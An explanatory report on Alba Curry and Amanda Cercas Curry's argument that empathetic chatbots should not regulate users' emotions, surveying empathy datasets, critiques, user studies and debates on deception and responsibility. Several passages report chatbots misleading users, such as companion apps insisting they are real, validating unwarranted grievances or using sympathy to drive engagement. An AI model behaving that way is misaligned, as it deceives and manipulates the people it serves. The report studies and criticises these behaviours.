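# Alba Curry and Amanda Cercas Curry's case against empathetic conversational AI

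## The paper and the research it answers

Conversational AI, here also called a chatbot, is software that holds a dialogue with a user in text or speech. Since about 2018, many researchers have tried to make chatbots empathetic, so that a user who mentions a bereavement or a promotion gets a reply worded as if the software understood and shared the feeling. In *Computer says "No"* (2023), Alba Curry and Amanda Cercas Curry argue that "emotional regulation has no place in conversational AI" and that empathetic responses are therefore "deeply morally problematic". Emotional regulation here means strengthening, weakening or changing the user's emotions.

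Curry is a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Leeds. According to her staff page, she works on anger in moral and political life and specialises in early Greek and Chinese philosophy. Cercas Curry is a computer scientist who had earlier studied how chatbots respond to abuse from users. When the paper was published, she was at MilaNLP, a language-technology group at Bocconi University in Milan. The eight-page paper appeared in July 2023 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a companion to the proceedings of the field's main conference. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. The ACL lists both authors under the surname Cercas Curry, so the paper may also be cited as Cercas Curry and Cercas Curry (2023).

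Curry and Cercas Curry open with three worries. The first is that replies that imitate a human lead people to treat the software as human. The second is that empathy requires both understanding an emotion and sharing it, and in their view no AI system can do either. The third is that even if a chatbot could identify what a user felt, someone would still have to ask why it should act on that feeling and what would follow. They leave the general ethics of anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to a machine, or designing it so that people do) to an existing literature and spend most of the paper on motives and outcomes. They allow that a chatbot that encourages well-earned pride may do no harm, and that one that tries to shift an emotion and fails has done nothing of consequence. They are concerned about chatbots that succeed in amplifying or damping an emotion when they should not have.

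The abstract is milder than the paper's thesis that chatbots should never regulate emotion. In it, Curry and Cercas Curry ask only that researchers "carefully consider whether and how to respond to users' emotions", which a reader could accept while rejecting the thesis.

### How empathy became a task for chatbots

Much of the research that Curry and Cercas Curry respond to rests on one dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, which Rashkin, Smith and colleagues introduced in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018). They hired 810 American crowdworkers and paired them for short chats. One worker, the speaker, chose from a list of 32 emotion words, such as "afraid", "proud" and "ashamed", described a time they had felt that way, and then talked about it with the other worker, the listener. The listener saw neither the word nor the description and was told to respond empathetically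 to what the speaker said. In one chat, the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night. The listener agrees that this is scary, asks what the noises might be, and wishes they could help. The dataset contains 24,850 conversations, averaging a little over four turns each.

The dataset let programmers train models for empathy and score the results. In the task, known as empathetic response generation, a model has to produce the listener's next line from the conversation so far. Rashkin and colleagues took models trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations and trained them further on the new data. They asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. With the further training, the score of a model that writes its own replies rose from 2.31 to 3.25, while the human listeners' replies scored 4.19.

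These scores measure how a line of text strikes an outside reader. In a further test, Rashkin and colleagues gave their models a hint along with the speaker's words, a guess at either the emotion or the topic. The strongest model, which picks its replies from existing ones, scored 3.93 with the emotion hint and 4.03 with the topic hint. The gap is within the margin of error, but the emotion hint was evidently no more useful than the topic hint. When a user told another model with the topic hint that someone had come to their door with a gun, it replied that it was glad to hear that.

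Rashkin and colleagues justify empathetic chatbots by pointing to studies in which a caring manner was associated with better results, for instance in medical consultations. Many of those studies concern people dealing with people, and applying them to machines rests on evidence that people often treat machines socially. Rashkin and colleagues also worried that models trained on internet conversations would pick up their callousness, which is a fair reason to want some correction. Others are more open about seeking engagement. In *Empathetic Conversational Systems*, a review of 44 papers, Sesagiri Raamkumar and Yang (2022) describe making systems more human, to improve engagement, as a key objective of the field. They found that most of the studies centred on EmpatheticDialogues and that none built a model of the individual user. The experiments in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement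 Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) still use that dataset.

### Questions sorted by their effect on the user

Curry and Cercas Curry most directly criticize *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Questions in Social Dialogs*, a 2022 paper based on this dataset. In it, Svikhnushina, Voinea and colleagues set out to classify the questions that listeners ask in EmpatheticDialogues, about 20,000 in all. They did so partly because people who ask follow-up questions come across as attentive and likeable, and a chatbot that did the same might too.

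Each question gets two labels. The "act" is one of nine things the question does on its face, such as requesting information or suggesting a solution. The "intent" is one of twelve effects the question should have on the other person's emotions: express interest, express concern, sympathize, offer relief, support, motivate, amplify pride, amplify joy, amplify excitement, de-escalate, pass judgement and moralize speaker. One act can serve several intents. Asking how old someone's daughter is requests information, but after the parent has described her success, it also amplifies the parent's pride.

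Two of the taxonomy's examples matter for the later argument. In the first, a speaker reports that a nephew has caught a huge bass, and the listener asks whether the speaker taught him to fish. Svikhnushina and colleagues label this "amplify pride", and Curry and Cercas Curry cite it as probably harmless. In the second, a speaker is disgusted that a neighbour has left trash all over the yard and refuses to clean it up. The listener agrees that it is disgusting and asks whether the speaker has tried talking to the neighbour. The label is "de-escalate", defined as calming someone who is agitated, angry or temporarily out of control. The example is gentler than that definition suggests, since the listener endorses the complaint and points towards doing something about it. The label does not distinguish soothing an emotion from dismissing it.

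Most of the questions do not plainly regulate emotion in the sense that troubles Curry and Cercas Curry. In the set that the researchers labelled by hand, 57% of questions simply express interest and another 20% express concern. The intents that most plainly push an emotion up or down (the three "amplify" labels, "offer relief" and "de-escalate") account for about one question in eight. The labels are also fairly unreliable. Crowdworkers who applied the intents to a larger sample reached an agreement score of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers settled differences by majority vote.

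Still, the criticism does apply to the taxonomy's practical purpose. Svikhnushina and colleagues want future chatbots to choose a questioning strategy based on the user's emotion and the conversation so far, so as to have a "desirable effect" on the user's emotional state. In practice, desirable seems to mean less negative and more positive. As evidence that the strategies work, they report that almost half of speakers' negative emotions eased after a question, while two thirds of positive ones persisted. This evidence is thin because they do not compare these conversations with ones in which the listener asked nothing, and because a speaker can count as calmer just by answering. In one of their examples, a cat has vomited on someone's shoes, the listener asks if it is ill, and the reply that it just ate too much counts as neutral.

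Svikhnushina and colleagues also suggest encouraging motivational questions and avoiding judgmental ones. Judgmental questions are already rare in the data, where "pass judgement" and "moralize speaker" together cover under 3% of the hand-labelled questions. In one of the moralizing examples, a parent broke the TV remote and blamed a child, and the listener asks whether the parent has apologised, which seems a good question. Training a chatbot to avoid such questions would mean taking a side on which feelings deserve a challenge, and they give no principle for choosing. Researchers still use the scheme, for example in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025).

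### What "empathy" means here

Curry and Cercas Curry take their definition of empathy from *Simulating empathic behavior in a social assistive robot* (De Carolis, Ferilli and Palestra, 2016), a paper about a small humanoid robot programmed to keep elderly people company at home. The paper defines empathy broadly, as a feeling through which someone "understands and shares another person's experiences and emotions". This is the sense that matters in the rest of this report. Curry and Cercas Curry also quote a looser definition, the "reactions of one individual to the observed experiences of another", but object that it explains very little about how anyone, let alone a chatbot, could empathize.

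The complaint is a little unfair to De Carolis and colleagues. They take the looser formula from the psychologist Mark Davis, but then distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding how another person feels) from affective empathy (responding with an emotion of one's own), and they built their robot around that distinction. Software classifies the user's face and voice as angry, sad, happy or neutral, a second component assigns the robot a simulated emotion in response, and the two together determine what the robot does. Elderly people in their user study clearly recognised the cognitive empathy, but did not always perceive the affective empathy as intended.

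The method De Carolis and colleagues used illustrates well what the critics object to, though. To learn how the robot should behave, they had two human caregivers keep diaries for a month. In one entry, a woman called Maria is moaning sadly at six in the evening. The caregiver does not know why, so she goes over, says she is sorry and asks what is wrong. She then records that Maria is less sad, but not what the sadness was about.

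Rashkin and colleagues define "empathetic responding" as understanding and acknowledging implied feelings, without having to share them, which is less demanding than De Carolis and colleagues' definition. The objection that software cannot feel what the user feels therefore has more force against De Carolis and colleagues' robot paper than against Rashkin and colleagues' benchmark, on which most of the field relies. Whether acknowledging a feeling without having one amounts to pretence is a separate question.

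### Two critiques from inside the field

Others had already criticised vague accounts of empathy. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, labelled 48 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Eight of the papers neither defined nor described empathy, ten left readers to infer what it meant, and ten more described it vaguely or conflated it with something else. Nineteen measured only its emotional side, using a single rating. Lahnala and colleagues want the field to take up cognitive empathy, especially seeing a situation from the other person's point of view, and to check a system's inferences against what that person reports having thought and felt.

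Curry and Cercas Curry answer that even a more specific definition of empathy would not solve the ethical problems. They are right on the central point, because a chatbot that understood a user's anger perfectly would still need some basis for deciding whether to calm it. But the two critiques are less independent than Curry and Cercas Curry suggest. One of their premises is that conversational AI cannot judge whether an emotion is appropriate, because it cannot understand the emotion. Progress of the kind that Lahnala and colleagues propose would make that premise harder to defend.

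Curry and Cercas Curry borrow the idea of an impostor from research on chatbot safety. *SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) sorts the dangers of open-ended chatbots into three effects. An instigator produces harmful content itself, a yea-sayer goes along with harmful content from the user, and an impostor gives a false impression of its nature or capabilities that could lead to harm. In the paper's example of an impostor, a person taking the opioid OxyContin asks Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks are safe that evening. Siri sets an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concludes that drinking is fine until ten. Curry and Cercas Curry suggest that an empathetic chatbot is also an impostor, because it has to pretend to understand the user's emotion.

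The fit depends on showing harm, which is immediately clear in the Siri case but not in a sympathetic phrase. "Yea-sayer" may be the better label for much of what worries Curry and Cercas Curry, since a chatbot that tells a user that an unwarranted grievance is understandable or justified is agreeing when it should not. However, Dinan and colleagues also mention an experiment in which empathetic replies to users who abused a chatbot worked better than generic attempts to avoid the subject.

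### From preprint to published version

Curry and Cercas Curry posted a first version of the paper on 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a revised one on 6 July 2023. The argument is the same in both, but the published version omits the preprint's epigraph and one of its footnotes. The epigraph is a line from Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who would risk feeling bad if it meant he could taste his dessert. The footnote responds to an obvious objection, that humans encourage the wrong emotions too, by saying that one party's doing something does not make it permissible for another.

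The source for the impostor idea also changed. The preprint cites an earlier paper by the same safety researchers, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), in which "impostor" covers only unsafe advice in critical situations such as medical emergencies. Applying the word to feigned understanding extended its meaning, and Curry and Cercas Curry presented it as an extension. *SafetyKit* defines the term more broadly, which made this use fairly natural.

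Two other additions are in tension. In the introduction, Curry and Cercas Curry now state that their argument applies to any use of empathetic AI, and give the care robot as one example. In a new Limitations section at the end, they allow that validating a user's emotions may be helpful or even required in some uses, "such as psychotherapy or educational chatbots". This is a large exception to a thesis that gives emotion regulation no place, and they do not explain how a chatbot in those settings would avoid the problems they describe.

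The same section briefly discusses ChatGPT. Curry and Cercas Curry note that such models "may well be unintentionally empathetic", and say developers should take care to prevent them from validating emotions the models cannot understand, much as they already try to prevent toxic output. Most of the paper criticises designers for trying to use empathy to keep users engaged, inflate pleasant feelings and soothe painful ones. That criticism of motives applies much less if nobody set out to make a model soothing, and the case then has to rest on how the replies affect people.

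### The wider collaboration

The paper belongs to a longer collaboration on emotions and language technology called Penelope, which combines philosophy, psychology and NLP, according to Cercas Curry's project page. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024), which is part of the project, reviews 154 papers on software that detects emotions in text or speech. It found little attention to how emotions vary with culture and demographics, emotion categories that suited the tasks poorly, inconsistent terminology and hardly any contact with other disciplines. Most datasets use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, a scheme in which guilt and loneliness both count as sadness. The same criticism applies to the care robot, with its three emotions and a neutral state. It applies less to EmpatheticDialogues, which has separate labels for guilty, lonely and ashamed.

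In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), the collaborators also tested five large language models for gendered stereotypes about emotion and found them in all five, according to the University of Leeds' news item on the research. Given the same events, the models tended to attribute anger to men and sadness to women. Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues extended the work to race and skin tone in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (2025). Neither study tested a chatbot's replies to users, but a system with the gender bias could easily console a woman who has good reason to be angry.

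## Whether a chatbot's empathy is a pretence, and whether that is wrong

Curry and Cercas Curry first argue that a chatbot's empathetic reply is only a performance, because the chatbot neither understands nor shares the user's emotion. They say this performance gives the user "a false sense of validity or importance", whatever its effect on the user's mood.

The last step is incomplete, since a performance need not mislead anyone. Curry and Cercas Curry write that when a reasonable person feels for someone else, this is proof that the other's emotional state matters. This remark about people supplies most of what is missing, because it treats empathy as evidence. A friend who is upset to hear how your boss treated you gives you some reason to think the treatment was bad, because the friend might have shrugged. A chatbot trained to be sympathetic would have expressed sympathy whether or not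 the treatment was bad.

Curry and Cercas Curry liken such systems to impostors and write that the systems "feign" empathy, though they never use the word "dishonest". Their main objection is to what designers use empathy for, and they say their problem "is not necessarily with empathy per se". Their thesis could therefore hold even if the argument about pretence fails. Later writers have taken that argument further. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), for example, relays the view that deploying a system that appears to care but does not may count as deception.

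### Which kind of empathy a chatbot would need

Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, add motivated empathy to the cognitive and affective empathy that the care-robot researchers distinguished. Motivated empathy is concern for the person's welfare, which others call compassion or empathic concern. Curry and Cercas Curry's definition requires understanding and sharing, but not concern.

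Schaich Borg and Read argue that the requirements for empathetic AI depend on its job, and they compare three medical jobs. Software that answers patients' questions online has to word its answers so that patients follow the advice and are not too ashamed to ask again. A care assistant that reminds and reassures an elderly person has to respond to that person's particular needs and vulnerabilities. Neither job obviously requires the software to feel anything. But in psychotherapy or the long-term care of chronic illness, some researchers hold that patients get the full benefit only if they sense that the carer has real feelings about their suffering. If that is right, software in this role must either have such feelings or create a false impression of them.

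In their Limitations section, Curry and Cercas Curry make an exception for two uses of empathetic AI, one of which is psychotherapy. This is awkward for them because, by the pretence argument, psychotherapy should be among the worst uses.

The strength of the pretence argument also depends on how a reply is worded. The argument is strong against a reply like "I'm heartbroken for you", which is a claim about the speaker and is false coming from a chatbot without feelings. But it is weak against simple acknowledgement such as "That sounds frightening", which is a comment on the situation and equally true whoever wrote it. Mark Davis, the psychologist whose looser formula the care-robot researchers borrowed, asks for similar precision in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). He wants to know whether people who say that AI provides empathy mean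 messages that show understanding or messages that offer compassion.

### Identifying an emotion and understanding it

In 2023 Curry and Cercas Curry wrote that no AI system could correctly identify an emotion. Later evidence counts against this, at least for written conversation. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and got a reply from either a person or an AI. The participants, who were better placed than anyone else to judge the replies, rated the AI's higher for accuracy and for making them feel understood.

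Outside readers have a similar impression. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed 641 people samples of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. Readers rated whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state on a five-point scale, giving the AI's advice 4.08 on average and the human advice 3.56. But the friend was hypothetical, so there was no actual emotion to detect.

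Checking a system against what someone really felt is harder. *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity for AI-Driven "Emotion" Recognition* (2026) points out that systems that read faces learn from labels supplied by human observers, so if the person in the picture is faking, the system learns to treat the faked emotion as correct. Curry and Cercas Curry raise a related worry, citing the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's doubts about reading emotions from faces or language at all. That worry applies to friends as much as to software, but they answer that people can read emotions even if they sometimes fail, and that this ability builds partly on people's own emotions. Researchers disagree about the role of those emotions. Schaich Borg and Read note that some theories put mirroring others' emotions at the core of all empathy, but also that people can pass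 the standard tests, in which they name the emotion on a photographed face, without feeling anything in particular.

Identifying an emotion is not the same as understanding it. The caregiver in the care-robot diaries could tell that Maria was sad, but nobody would say she understood Maria's sadness, because she did not know why Maria was sad. She would also have needed to know what the sadness was about, whether it was warranted and what might follow from it. But a chatbot's output can get all of these things right or wrong, and researchers can test whether it does. A model that reliably gets them right lacks only its own experience of emotions such as grief or anger. Curry and Cercas Curry could insist that this experience is what matters, but then "chatbots cannot understand emotions" is no longer a separate premise from "chatbots cannot feel them". It is also far from obvious that one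 has to feel anger to judge whether someone else's is warranted.

### Three critics of human empathy

Even real empathy might not be desirable in a chatbot. Curry and Cercas Curry summarise three critics of human empathy. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that empathy is easy to manipulate, for instance in a trial, and that it is partial, since people feel more for those they see as belonging to their own race. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy*, calls it a capricious emotion that drives much inequality and immorality, and recommends a more distanced "rational compassion". Fritz Breithaupt, in *The Dark Sides of Empathy*, argues that people commit atrocities because their empathy succeeds rather than because they lack it, since a torturer, for example, has to know what will hurt.

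Curry and Cercas Curry conclude that designers would have to counter empathy's prejudices. They imagine a care robot that chooses to help some people over others because of its empathetic reactions. They also think everyone should be wary of the future uses of a system that can tell what pains people as well as what pleases them. If Bloom is right, they add, chatbots should perhaps stop imitating human beings and become "agents of rational compassion". They leave open whether this is feasible.

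Some of this is hard to reconcile with the pretence argument. Prinz and Bloom object that feelings distort judgement, but software without feelings cannot go wrong in that way. (It can pick up prejudice from its training data, as the research on anger and sadness showed, but that is a different fault with a different remedy.) Breithaupt's warning applies better to chatbots, because it requires only accurate knowledge of what hurts. Rational compassion raises the original problem again, because compassion includes wanting to relieve suffering, and Curry and Cercas Curry would presumably deny that a chatbot wants anything. If behaving compassionately is enough to make a chatbot an agent of compassion, they need to explain why behaving empathetically is only a pretence.

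### The case for empathic AI

Bloom has since argued in favour of chatbots that express empathy. He co-wrote the best-known case for them, *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), with the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Daryl Cameron and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. They decline to debate whether the empathy is real, and ask whether the people who receive it feel understood and cared for, and whether that does them any good. This is less of a reversal for Bloom than it looks, because his book is about how feeling empathy distorts the judgement of the person who feels it, and a chatbot might comfort people without that distortion.

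Much of Inzlicht and colleagues' evidence was indirect. In a study of medical questions posted on Reddit, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of 585 cases and found them more empathetic, but the patients themselves did not rate the answers. Inzlicht and colleagues also cite findings that people disclose more to a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged, and that they feel as good afterwards as if they had confided in a person. In their own informal trials, ChatGPT's expressions of empathy did not decline over time and were no weaker for strangers or for particular ethnic or religious groups.

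Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, gives a deflating explanation for such high ratings. A language model draws on a vast number of human replies, and blending them removes the flaws of any single one, much as the average of many guesses is usually better than most of the guesses. On his account, the user gets a synthesis of human empathy. That may explain why the words are good, but none of the people who wrote the original replies was responding to this user.

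Inzlicht and colleagues concede that deploying empathic AI without telling users is "dishonest and manipulative", which is stronger language than Curry and Cercas Curry use. They also accept that people who get used to inexhaustible sympathy may find their friends disappointing, and that a company could exploit the trust its product inspires. Unconditional empathy could also encourage harmful behaviour, for example by validating someone's desire to exploit people close to them. They say empathy therefore needs "moral discernment", and that it is an open question whether AI is capable of it. This is very close to Curry and Cercas Curry's main objection. On the narrower question of pretence, the two sides disagree about whether telling the user the truth is enough.

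### Whether telling the user is enough

Most people who use ChatGPT know that it is a machine. When Inzlicht and colleagues tried it, its output was full of sympathy but included a disclaimer that ChatGPT could not share feelings the way humans do. If a user believes the disclaimer, it is hard to say what falsehood they have been led to accept.

One answer is that people mostly anthropomorphize automatically, without any considered belief that a computer has human traits. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) cite psychological research suggesting this in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, which reviews the systems' human-like cues, including voices, hesitations such as "um", the pronoun "I", and the "pseudo-empathy" that Curry and Cercas Curry had criticised. Even a reply that denies having human traits can contain these cues. In the paper's leading example, a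 user mentions the feeling of sun on the skin, and the system says it has no body or emotions but adds "I understand that many people enjoy" it. Abercrombie and colleagues would have the system refer instead to what its training data suggests.

*Mirages* is more moderate than *Computer says "No"*. Abercrombie and colleagues object to gratuitous human-like features and think context decides which ones are appropriate. They worry less about someone shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner than about a dialogue system marketed as "empathetic". Judging these features by context is fairer than a ban. By that standard, a general-purpose assistant that disclaims feelings does fairly well, but a companion app sold on its warmth does badly.

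Users of companion apps can know that a companion is virtual and still feel that it exists. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one man described sending his AI companion photos of his terrible staff meals, to which it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said they both knew that she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". Other users' companions had insisted that they were real, which is false and can be condemned without a theory of empathy.

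Defenders often compare a chatbot's empathy to fiction. People weep over characters they know do not exist, and nobody accuses the novelist of fraud. Mallory develops a philosophical account along these lines in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, and Inzlicht and colleagues compare attachment to a chatbot with attachment to a television character. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, find the comparison illuminating but deny that it resolves the ethical concerns. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) suggests one reason why. When a character in an adventure game apologises, both the wrong and the apology are part of the game. A bereaved user's loss is real, and so are any decisions they make after the conversation. The same paper notes that the companion app Replika is marketed as "the AI companion who cares", which invites users to see it as more than a character.

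Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that works through the patient's expectations. He argues that even clear benefits may not justify using it. The comparison counts most against empathic AI when the benefit depends on a lie, as when a doctor passes off a sugar pill as medicine. But a doctor can also tell the patient that the pill is a placebo, and a clearly labelled chatbot is more like that. Marketing makes this distinction less clear. *Triadic relations in healthcare* (2025) cites research in which people who were told that a chatbot was designed to be caring rated it as more empathetic, trustworthy and effective, although it behaved no differently.

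### How much the label changes

Researchers can measure how much the comfort of an empathetic reply depends on believing that a person wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one of them, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Some believed it was coming from an AI and others from another participant, but GPT-4 wrote all the replies. People who thought a human had written theirs rated it as more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations, a modest difference. Across the nine studies, replies labelled as human also left people with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the emotion and caring about the person, which are the things a machine is least able to do.

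The result has held up in a small replication, a class project titled *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Zhao (2025) used a Gemini model and 272 participants and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. Zhao excluded eight other people because the model's reply was irrelevant to what they had described. One of them had written only "Asking about natal charts", and the model explained what natal charts are.

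Because the human label was false, these gaps are a rough estimate of what a company would gain by passing off its chatbot as a person. Festor and colleagues found smaller gaps. In their first experiment the label made no significant difference, though they excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly. In a second experiment, with 500 participants and a more prominent label, calling the advice AI-generated lowered its score for sharing the friend's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5, and its overall quality rating from 3.91 to 3.60. The gaps may have been smaller because participants were judging advice to someone else.

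Wenger and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, truthfully labelled responses as human or AI in three experiments. Participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died, and then chose a human or an AI to respond. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's responses higher. The difference was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants had written the human responses, but about 0.2 points when the human responses were a selection of high-quality ones, some of them by trained crisis responders.

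So a chatbot's empathy seems to keep most of its appeal when people are told that it comes from a chatbot. For Inzlicht and colleagues this is good news, since it means that the comfort does not depend on deceit. Curry and Cercas Curry could reply that if sympathy is supposed to be evidence that a feeling matters, people who know it is automatic should discount it heavily, and they discount it only a little. But the experiments measured whether people felt heard, not whether they became more convinced that they were in the right. Although feeling heard by a machine is harmless enough, it would be a mistake to conclude from its sympathy that a grievance is justified, and a label may do little to prevent that mistake.

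Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher whose earlier work on responsibility Curry and Cercas Curry cite, criticised chatbots' empathy at a Harvard panel in April 2026, which the Harvard Gazette reported in *The perils of seeking empathy from a chatbot*. She called it a simulation and a design feature that lulls users into thinking that the chatbot understands them and has their best interests at heart. "There is no one there on the other side of the screen," she said. Her version of the argument is the hardest to answer with a disclaimer, because users can know that they are talking to software and still assume that it is on their side. Whether that assumption is false depends on what the company has trained the software to do, and users have good reason to doubt it if the company uses sympathy to keep them talking.

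## Which emotions a chatbot should soothe or encourage, and who answers for mistakes

Curry and Cercas Curry's central argument is about which emotions a chatbot should soothe or encourage. They intend it to hold even if the chatbot identifies every emotion correctly, and they begin with what emotions do for people.

### What emotions are for

On their account, emotions inform people (their epistemic role) and move people to act (their conative role). Grief illustrates the epistemic role. When you grieve, you learn how much you valued what you lost, which you may not have known before, and your friends and family may learn it too. An observer can also learn from your family's response, for instance whether people there think it acceptable to express grief.

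Their example of the conative role is anger. If your boss denies someone a deserved promotion because of their gender, your anger presents this as an injustice and moves you to write a complaint or speak to HR. One might object that a calm person could also notice the injustice and complain. In a footnote to the preprint, Curry and Cercas Curry reply that there are good reasons to doubt pure reason could do this. They hardly need a claim this strong; it is enough that angry people are more likely to complain.

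Anger, shame and envy are called negative emotions because they hurt, but Curry and Cercas Curry stress that this does not make them bad. If you are angry about an injustice, a chatbot that calms you only because anger is unpleasant leaves the injustice in place and makes you less likely to act against it. They write that people should be free of negative emotions because "there is nothing to be upset about", not because someone has devised "an emotional pacifier". They fear that this kind of soothing leads towards a "one-noted" happiness that consists only of the absence of negative emotions.

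The worry describes real systems fairly well. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *From Regulation to Support*, reviewed 53 studies of technology meant to change people's emotions in care settings, and found that most of it aimed to lower negative emotions and raise positive ones. They criticise systems that tell sad people to cheer up or offer angry people breathing exercises, and point out that frustration may lead patients to ask for what they need. Psychologists call the aim of these systems hedonic emotion regulation. Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, explain that psychologists contrast it with utilitarian regulation, which judges an emotion by what it does. The pacifier argument is an objection to hedonic regulation. A chatbot designed for utilitarian regulation might leave anger alone, or even intensify it.

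The argument also has a limit that Curry and Cercas Curry do not discuss: an emotion can outlast its usefulness. Someone who has already sent the complaint and is still lying awake furious learns nothing more from the anger, so soothing it does little harm.

### Four ways an emotion can be wrong

Some painful emotions do deserve soothing, and some pleasant ones deserve a challenge. Curry and Cercas Curry list four grounds on which people criticise emotions:

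- An emotion is unfitting if it misrepresents its object. You might be proud of a nephew's maths results when in fact he cheated.
- It is unreasonable if it rests on bad grounds. Someone may be terrified of tsunamis because they believe that tsunamis cause genetic mutations. The fear is fitting, since tsunamis are dangerous, but the reason for it is a poor one.
- It is imprudent if it is bad for the person who has it. Anger at a gunman may be both fitting and reasonable, and still get you killed.
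- It is morally objectionable if it presents its object in an unacceptable way, as schadenfreude presents another person's pain as laughable.

Any emotion, pleasant or painful, can pass some of these tests and fail others. So a chatbot that detects only that a user is proud or angry has no basis for encouraging or soothing the feeling. This is what Curry and Cercas Curry mean when they say that conversational AI lacks "a sound value system" for choosing. They don't supply one either, since they give no rule for when the tests conflict.

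The gunman example also proves slightly less than they want. They warn against showing him anger, but you could stay angry and hide it. This suggests an option they overlook, which is for a chatbot to advise on what to do with an emotion without trying to change it.

A friend also considers your character. If you find it hard to stand up for yourself, a friend may encourage your anger so that you fight back. If you tend to be arrogant, the friend may play down your pride even when you have earned it. To do the same, a chatbot would need to know what the user is like, and someone would have to decide which traits are desirable.

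This example is hard to reconcile with the complaint about pacifiers, because here the good friend dampens a warranted emotion. Curry and Cercas Curry evidently think other things matter besides whether an emotion is warranted. But a company that tried to improve its users' characters would be harder to defend than one that only wanted to cheer them up.

### One user, four tests

Suppose a user writes that she is furious because her manager promoted a less experienced man over her. The chatbot correctly identifies her anger.

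Whether the anger is fitting depends on whether the decision was unjust. The chatbot would need to know the criteria for the promotion, how well each candidate met them, and whether gender played a part. It has only one person's account, and the manager may have had reasons he never gave her.

Whether it is reasonable is a separate matter that depends on her evidence. The manager may have discriminated against her even though her only evidence is a remark she misheard. Or he may have decided fairly this time, after years of promoting only men, in which case her suspicion is reasonable but mistaken.

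Whether her anger is prudent depends on what she is likely to do and what she can afford. It may help her if it leads her to ask for written reasons, but may not if it leads her to resign tonight, especially if she has no savings. The moral test depends on what she is angry about, which may be an unfair decision or her manager's nationality. Finally, she may be someone who never complains, or someone who has fallen out with every manager she has had.

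A friend would know some of this, though a friend also hears only one side. A chatbot can acknowledge that the news must be a blow, ask what reason the manager gave, and help her draft a polite request for an explanation, which is useful whether or not her anger turns out to be fitting. So the chatbot's ignorance is a strong reason not to tell her either that things will look better in the morning or that the manager is a sexist, but a weak reason not to engage with her anger at all. Asking questions can only help so much, however, because all the answers come from the person whose judgement is in question.

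Telling her that the manager is a sexist would be the opposite mistake to soothing her, and officials now worry about it a good deal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children and chatbots, quotes a letter to AI developers from 42 state attorneys general, whose concerns include chatbots "fueling anger" and "reinforcing negative emotions". Curry and Cercas Curry's four tests cover both mistakes, which is a strength of their approach. The tests also show that the second concern is too broad, since some negative emotions deserve reinforcement.

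### Who answers for a mistake

Curry and Cercas Curry argue that a person who chooses to calm or provoke someone is morally responsible for the consequences if they get it wrong. A dialogue system "cannot be held accountable", so they ask who is responsible instead. They leave the question open and refer readers to Carissa Véliz.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are not moral agents for the same reason. A moral agent has to respond to reasons and be answerable to others. Both require caring about something, and nothing without feelings can care. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing,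 but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they do.

Her reply to those who think behaving like a moral agent is enough also applies to chatbots. A programmer might instruct a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. The rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception, but the machine is still following a proxy and will go wrong in some case nobody foresaw. A user's improved mood is also a proxy. Users who feel better are often better off, but not when a chatbot has talked them out of a justified complaint.

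Véliz, though, supports Curry and Cercas Curry less on responsibility than they suggest, because she does not conclude that nobody is accountable. She writes that people wronged by an algorithm seek redress from those who designed it, put it to use and were supposed to supervise it. Her main worry about treating algorithms as moral agents is that these people would escape responsibility. Like an algorithm, a medicine cannot be held accountable, and the usual remedy is to regulate its manufacturer.

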